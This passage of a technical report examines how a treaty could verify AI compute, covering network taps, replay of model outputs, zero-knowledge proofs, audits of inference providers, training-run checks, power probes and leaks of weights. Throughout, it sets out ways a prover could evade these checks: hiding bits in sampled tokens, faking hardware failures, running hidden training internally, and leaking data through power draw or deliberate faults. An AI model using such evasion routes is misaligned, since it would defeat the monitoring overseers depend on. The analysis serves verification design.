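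Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned the earlier classification by Rinberg and colleagues into an alarm that goes off at the first "dangerous" token. It flagged at least 98% of honest streams and never detected the attacker who didn't know the seed. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method, because Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how to combine evidence from many tokens. But the result does show that the classification can't serve as an alarm by itself.

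The attacker who knows the seed matters more for a treaty, because the prover runs the whole server. To keep the seed secret, the two sides would have to move the random choice of tokens to a separate device. In the test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker hid about 2,100 bits in 250 answers without being noticed. That is a tiny part of a model, but enough for sixteen 128-bit encryption keys.

### What an audit costs

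Replay requires someone to run the prover's model, which is why the gateway design needs a sealed facility. The prover could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, and an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take 18 days.

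The second figure assumes a separate proof for each token. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a single proof covered 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100 GPU. If a checker needs only one pass over each finished answer, that GPU could produce 459 proofs in a little over four days. That is feasible for a small model, but such proofs use whole numbers and don't yet reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

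*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing system, based on occasional proofs, for customers who suspect a provider of substituting a cheaper model or charging for tokens it never produced. The provider commits to its model in advance and saves about a kilobyte of data per token while serving each request. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for a proof only after receiving an answer. The proof shows how far the model's scores were from those of a high-precision reference run.

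The check is designed to avoid false alarms, and Guo and colleagues estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than one honest request in 100,000. It flagged as few as 1.3% of requests when a provider used 8-bit arithmetic instead of the promised 16-bit, and at least 42% when a provider replaced a large model with a smaller one. With 3,000 audits a day and an alarm at four flagged requests, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests has at least a 30% chance of being caught on any given day and is almost certain to be caught within a month.

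Saving the extra data slowed the service by 0.3% to 1%. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one. For a service with a billion requests a day, 3,000 audits a day would add the equivalent of at most 0.27% more requests.

These low overheads don't apply directly to verifying a treaty. The prototype ran the reference calculation in a trusted execution environment instead of using zero-knowledge proofs, and that environment was based on Intel's TDX, whose attestation TEE.fail broke. Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save money, and exclude attacks that need extra computing. A government that wants to hide a military project may be willing to use the extra computing.

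### Making replay exact

Both the false alarms and the hidden messages come from tolerating rounding differences, so the most promising improvement is to require an exact match. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a GPU's arithmetic is usually repeatable if the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together stay the same. The prover could record these details, and the checker could then repeat the calculation exactly, either on the same type of GPU or with software that emulates one. Cankaya has done this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using an emulator that is not yet optimised for speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also published software for its V4 model that gives the same result however many requests the GPU processes together.

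Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because companies use many kinds of hardware and software. This is a good argument about today's market, where a customer can't demand records of the hardware and software used, but a treaty could require those records.

Exact replay wouldn't remove every hidden channel. In principle, a prover could process a request in batches of different sizes until the rounding favoured the token they wanted, and the record would still be correct. They could also fake hardware failures and choose where an answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that faked failures could send about a kilobit a day from 200,000 GPUs without exceeding the normal failure rate. That is negligible for bulk data compared with 40 million bits per second, but enough for a few encryption keys.

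Another option is to have the gateway choose each token instead of the server. The server would send the gateway the scores of about 50 leading candidates, and the gateway would add a little noise to the scores and choose one candidate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would delay each token by less than 0.02%, but they haven't tested it or measured how the noise affects the quality of answers.

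### Storage, encryption and what comes in

The prover has to store all the traffic for as long as the verifier may ask about it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each would generate 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year if every token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper. Hard drives to store this would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. Sending several tokens in each wrapper and compressing the data could reduce the amount by orders of magnitude. Storage is therefore a weak objection to recording the traffic of text services. The estimate doesn't cover services that produce images or video.

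Sending single tokens can also let the verifier work out the tokens from their hashes. If a hash covers one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier can hash the wrapper with each of the 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens per message, or computing one hash for every hundred packets, which leaves too many combinations to try.

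Verification can also work when traffic inside the data center is encrypted. The gateway can hash the encrypted traffic, and the prover can store the keys and submit them with the data when challenged. A prover who chooses the keys could hide messages in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys jointly, like the random numbers for packet headers.

The design has no solution for inputs, so it limits only outputs. Users can write or upload anything, so a prompt or picture may contain hidden instructions for an undeclared program, and replaying the declared model wouldn't reveal them. A gateway could reword prompts without changing their meaning, but this might make the answers worse. Much of the traffic in both directions, such as remote logins, file transfers and temperature readings, has nothing to do with a model. It is an open question how much of this traffic a prover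 could explain by recomputation.

Replay also can't show that a request was allowed. If the agreement bans using an approved model to write cyberweapons, a record of the model writing one will still pass, because the model did produce that output. The checking facility would need separate software to judge the content.

### Training runs

All the replay experiments described here used finished models. Checking a training run is harder, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. To repeat one step, the checker needs the complete state of the model just before it.

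How much computation the checker must repeat depends on how often the prover saves that state. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and 1% of them are false. If the prover saves the state before every step, the checker can have a 99% chance of finding a false step by repeating about 459 single steps, or 0.5% of the run. If the prover saves it every 100 steps, the checker has to repeat whole blocks of 100. If the false steps fill 10 of the 1,000 blocks, the same 99% chance requires repeating 368 blocks, or 37% of the run. Saving more often reduces the computation needed for checking but requires more storage and slows training.

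Most training traffic also stays inside the data center. A gateway at the boundary can record the training data going in and perhaps the finished model coming out, but not the exchanges between GPUs that show what happened during training.

### Work that stays inside

The strongest objection to the gateway is that it doesn't observe computation. A prover could train an undeclared model and keep it in the building. Random checks won't find that work, because the prover has no record of it for the verifier to sample. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents the prover from taking the results of hidden work out of the building but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. They are most concerned about hidden work with short results, such as the answer to a strategic question.

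One response is to put taps inside the data center as well. Cankaya's system overview suggests tapping the links between groups of a few hundred accelerators, since a group of that size is enough to serve a large language model. The links within a group then need no taps, and a hidden training run that uses several groups has to send its data across a monitored link. Declared training needs larger groups, or taps on the fast links that carry the GPUs' intermediate results. Those links carry so much data that the taps would probably have to record only random samples. Engineers at Amodo Design are testing whether passive splitters work at such speeds.

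The verifier could also test what is in the machines' memory by sending enough random data to fill it and then asking for randomly chosen pieces back within a strict time limit. Ordinary memory responds in about 100 billionths of a second. Fetching the data from another server takes ten to twenty times as long, and reading it from even a very fast disk takes longer still. An answer within the limit therefore shows that the random data are in memory and have displaced any hidden model. Filling the memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, during which they can't do other work, and wiping their disks takes hours. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can time the answers precisely enough to tell one server's memory from another's.

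Finally, the verifier can compare the recorded work with the hardware's capacity, as with workload certificates. Some of the unexplained capacity will be genuine idle time. A current probe could help distinguish this from hidden training, because a GPU draws much more power when training than when idle.

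## Whether a verifier's access could itself expose the model

Every verification method puts someone else's equipment, software or staff close to the operator's model, so an operator who fears theft has to consider what they could steal. This fear is reasonable between rival states. The worst case in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a verifier who works with its own government and companies to steal the prover's weights, code and training data.

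| Method | What it has to read | What reaches the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The loaded software | A signed hash |
| Power probe | The GPU's supply current | The whole recording, unless something reduces it first |
| Network tap | Everything that crosses the boundary | Hashes |
| Replay | The challenged records and the weights | A verdict |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, on the prover's own machines | The proof and usually the architecture |

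Attestation exposes the least, because a hash of the firmware contains no information about the weights. The power probe is the only method that normally gives the verifier a raw physical measurement.

### How fast a probe has to listen

The probes that identify workloads are much slower than the one that recovered weights. The last column of the table uses the 920 megahertz clock of the small GPU that Horvath and colleagues attacked in *Kraken*.

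| Measurement | Samples per second | Clock cycles per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, weights | 20 billion | 0.05 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, workloads | 10 million | 92 |
| Kimpson, workloads | 200,000 | 4,600 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, reduced 256-fold | 39,000 | 23,600 |

Horvath and colleagues didn't need all that speed. Averaging over three to five clock cycles made the leak clearer, because the GPU handles a given weight at slightly different times from run to run. But five cycles still last only about five billionths of a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the useful signal for AI workloads below about 20 kilohertz, where one oscillation lasts 50 millionths of a second or more.

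A rough calculation shows how much a slow probe would hamper a thief. Suppose a weight affects the current for about four cycles. If the probe adds up the current over *N* cycles, the weight's contribution stays the same, but independent noise grows with √*N*. The correlation therefore falls with √*N*, and the number of traces an attacker needs rises in proportion to *N*:

$$\frac{n_{\text{slow}}}{n_{\text{fast}}} \approx \frac{23{,}600}{4} = 5{,}900$$

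The near-field attack needed between 100,000 and 300,000 traces, so the slow version would need between 590 million and 1.8 billion. Recording that many traces for the first layer of a tiny network would take between ten months and two and a half years at the speed of *BarraCUDA*. A probe on a supply cable would do worse than one held over the chip, because it picks up signals from every part of the GPU at once.

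This makes it plausible that no one can steal a large model with a slow probe, but doesn't prove it. A verifier's probe might stay in place for years. A language model also uses each weight for every token in a batch, and if many of those uses fall within one sample, their signals could add up. No published test appears to have measured what a slow probe on the supply cable reveals about weights.

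### A slow recording can contain fast signals

Unless it is filtered out before sampling, a fast signal stays in a slowly sampled recording and appears as a slower one. For example, a digitiser that takes 200,000 readings per second gets the same readings from a 210 kilohertz signal as from a 10 kilohertz one.

Kimpson did not use a filter that would have prevented this. During training, the disguised signals added at most 0.32% to the variation in the recording, but when the GPU was idle they may have been up to 13 times as large as the genuine slow signal. An operator should therefore insist on an electrical filter in front of the digitiser. The filter can be made from a few simple components and no chip, so both sides could inspect it.

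Even a well-filtered signal could reveal what a model is doing. The attack that estimated a writer's age from a shared GPU's power draw used readings 20 milliseconds apart, and Energon identified a language model's family from power and temperature readings. A 20 kilohertz filter would not block either attack. Both contradict Gargiulo and Kulp's description of the GPU's own telemetry as "privacy-preserving".

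Lists of experts might get through as well. Nuriyev and Kulp put the information in these lists at no more than 206 bits per token. A model writing 100 tokens per second for one user would produce at most 20,600 bits of routing information per second. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, a 20 kilohertz band can carry that much if the signal is slightly stronger than the noise:

$$20{,}000 \times \log_2(1 + 1.04) \approx 20{,}600$$

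The filter alone therefore can't rule out the leak. But the current may not contain such a clear signal, especially on a server that handles many users at once.

Kimpson's method adds a risk because it needs labelled recordings of known workloads on the prover's GPU, which a thief would also want in order to practise an attack. Baker and colleagues propose a hybrid that avoids this risk by making the reference recordings on the verifier's hardware, but the detector then has to work on chips that were never recorded.

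The probe could also serve as the receiver for a covert channel. If the verifier's side had planted malicious software on the server, that software could send data by varying the power draw. At the 1 kilobit per second that MIRI lists for such software, sending a 128-bit key would take about an eighth of a second. The filter would not necessarily stop the signal.

The best protection is to keep the recording away from the verifier. Kimpson's detector reduces each five-second window, about a million readings, to 25 numbers and then to one score. A sealed box beside the GPU could do this and send out only an alarm. At one bit per second, sending out a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than 17,000 years. But an encryption key would take only about two minutes, so the prover would also have to check that the alarms had a real cause.

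### Where the plaintext goes

A network tap contains a processor that belongs to the verifier and reads prompts and answers in plaintext. Secrecy depends on controlling the processor's only exit, an optical fibre that the prover also monitors. According to Cankaya's system overview, a dishonest verifier could try to hide information in the light on that fibre, get a signal past the building's defences, or compromise the inspectors and guards. The taps don't send timestamps, because the last digits of a time could carry a message, so each side records for itself when a hash arrives.

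The hashes reveal nothing about the content as long as the verifier can't guess it. But the number of hashes shows roughly how much traffic passed, which a company may prefer to keep private.

After a challenge, the plaintext goes to the sealed checking facility inside the prover's data center, and no copy leaves the building, even in encrypted form. If the records pass, the facility by default releases at most the hashes that the verifier challenged. If they fail, it can also identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

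The risk is concentrated in this facility because it needs the model's exact weights to repeat a computation, and one of its computers belongs to the verifier. Cankaya accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second from the prover's servers, but warns that even a few bits leaked from this facility could matter. The verifier's computer could, for example, search the confidential records for a particular military project, and one bit would be enough to report whether it found anything.

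One of the facility's computers could leak a bit to the verifier by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The facility releases a result only when its computers agree, so the verifier would notice a missing result. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and suggests limiting how many faults the two sides tolerate. The leak can be larger, because which check the computer spoils also carries information. One fault in a batch of 459 checks can encode nearly 9 bits, so about 15 such faults could leak a 128-bit key. Releasing a single verdict for the whole batch would prevent most of this extra leakage.

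Where to put these facilities is unresolved. Building one in every data center would keep all the data on site, but the prover would have many places to guard. A few shared facilities would be easier to secure, but confidential data would have to be sent to them.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for such a facility, since no computer belonging to the verifier would handle the secrets. However, the usual systems hide the weights but not the architecture, because the proof's structure follows the model's. Cankaya cites a method that also hides the architecture of convolutional networks, revealing only their approximate size.

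Proofs that need less computation can expose more of the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to the values calculated during a run and later reveals some of them for the verifier to check. These can include the model's internal values or secret parameters, and the paper leaves hiding them to future work. One audit would reveal only a tiny part of a large model, but repeated audits would reveal more.

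*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines the goal as checking a claim without learning anything about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals. Even a proof that fully meets this goal reveals the claim, so a competitor who saw proof that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computation would learn that upper limit.

### Logs that support a claim without showing the data

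Replay requires records that may themselves be trade secrets, such as how many requests the GPU processes together and how the operator divides the model among machines. In the auditing system by Guo and colleagues, the server also saves the model's scores whenever the model chooses a token or an expert. This log can be nearly as sensitive as the conversation, since Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed most of a text from the expert choices alone. Only a commitment to the log leaves the server, and the provider can delete the data after a set time if nobody requests an audit.

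Ordinary computer logs pose the same conflict. Administrators want them to capture as much detail as possible, but the details may include sensitive information (Lee, 2023, *Logs and Side Channels*).

Fellows working with Gabriel Kulp took up this problem in 2026, in a project that MATS describes as "logging for verification without leaking data". Cryptography offers some standard tools for it. Suppose each entry in a log says either "training" or "inference". The prover can hide each entry by attaching a long random number to it before hashing it. Without that number, the verifier could hash both words and see which result matches. The prover reveals the number only when the verifier challenges that entry.

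The prover can also combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, which serves as a commitment to the whole log. For a log of about a million entries, this takes 20 rounds. To open one entry, the prover reveals it along with 20 other hashes. The verifier can then check that the entry was in the log without seeing the other entries.

*INTCC* (2026) describes a system in which an auditor can check a log of what a program did without seeing any of its entries. The prover commits to the log and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it follows the agreed rules. This protects business secrets that the log would expose, such as how a company tunes its models. The proof doesn't show that the log is accurate. For that, INTCC relies on attestation, which physical attacks have broken on some processors.

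### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. The radiation from a warhead can help show that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement could also reveal its design. An information barrier is a closed system that takes the measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only "yes" or "no".

Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware for one specific operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

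The analogy to warhead inspection fits a power probe well because the measurement is narrow, the calculation is small enough for a simple processor, and the verifier needs only an alarm. The main difference is that a warhead inspection is a single event, while a probe runs continuously and needs new reference recordings whenever the declared work changes.

It fits replay much less well. The checking facility has to run large models and new screening programs, and Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to produce electronics that both sides trust, but have not succeeded for anything beyond very simple tasks. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Cankaya's design therefore relies on separate computers that check one another instead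 of a single trusted device.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also notes that checking rules on AI may require access to the content of computations, but a person standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about that content without tools. Human inspectors are therefore less useful than at a nuclear site, but also less dangerous to the operator's secrets, provided they bring no equipment of their own.

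### When protecting the weights blinds the monitor

Some defences against theft would barely affect a slow power probe. Masking and shuffling work at the scale of single operations, so the much longer phases of training should remain visible. A metal enclosure also wouldn't affect a probe placed inside it.

Monitoring also remains possible with filters on the power lines. Filters built to TEMPEST, a set of American specifications against electronic eavesdropping, block high-frequency signals but typically let through a band in the kilohertz range, and workload identification uses roughly the same band.

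The conflict arises when a defence also covers that band. The noise that MIRI would add to the power cables could drown out the signal for a meter outside. MIRI notes that sensors can be placed before the point where the defences weaken a signal, so a probe close to the GPU could avoid much of the problem. The verifier could also subtract the noise if they control its source, but then the noise would protect the model only from other people.

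Padding is harder to reconcile with monitoring. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest adding dummy work to hide which experts are active, and "removing or securing nearby sensors", which would include a verifier's probe. Dummy work that fills the dip in current during the optimizer update could also hide that training is taking place. The prover could also claim that unexplained computing was padding. Padding the DNA model described earlier took 38% more processing slots, and a verifier would want to confirm that those slots contained only dummy work. The prover could make the dummy work reproducible so that the checking facility can repeat it.

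Randomised defences create a similar problem for replay. With the Edge TPU defence by Kurian and colleagues, a checker can't expect the same output without a list of which version of each layer ran. But a verifier who had both that list and power recordings could undo much of the protection, so the list would have to go to the sealed facility and stay there.

The designs that avoid most of these conflicts separate the two signals by speed. The operator masks or shuffles individual operations but leaves the slow pattern unchanged, so that a filtered probe inside the shielding can measure it and send out only an alarm. These designs would protect the weights better than the prompts, because the slow pattern may also reveal expert routing, which depends on the prompt.

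### An experiment that would decide it

An easy first step would be to take near-field recordings from which an attack has already recovered weights, filter out everything above 20 kilohertz and repeat the attack. If the attack still worked, the case for a slow probe would no longer hold. If it failed, the result would apply only to that small GPU and that attack method.

The decisive experiment would use a data center GPU. One team would load models with the same architecture but different trained weights, and keep the weights secret. A second team would receive only what a verifier gets: the filtered recordings of electrical current and the declared workloads. They would try to tell the models apart, identify the text being processed, work out which experts the model used, and finally recover a weight. The experiment would also run a workload detector on the same recordings to measure how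 well it still recognises training after the filtering.

The teams would then repeat this with different filters and with masking, noise and padding switched on. If the detector worked at a setting where the attackers did no better than chance, that would show that the two goals are compatible under those conditions. In two studies, Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used an H200 hosted by the engineering company Amodo Design, so a suitable machine exists.

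A negative result would be weak evidence unless it came from a large number of recordings. By the formula for the standard leakage test, a million recordings per group can reliably rule out only differences larger than roughly 0.006 standard deviations. A permanent probe on a GPU that runs a model 100 times a second would collect about three billion recordings in a year, enough to detect differences around forty times smaller. An agreement could narrow this gap between the test and the probe by requiring the sealed box to delete its recordings as soon as it has calculated a score.
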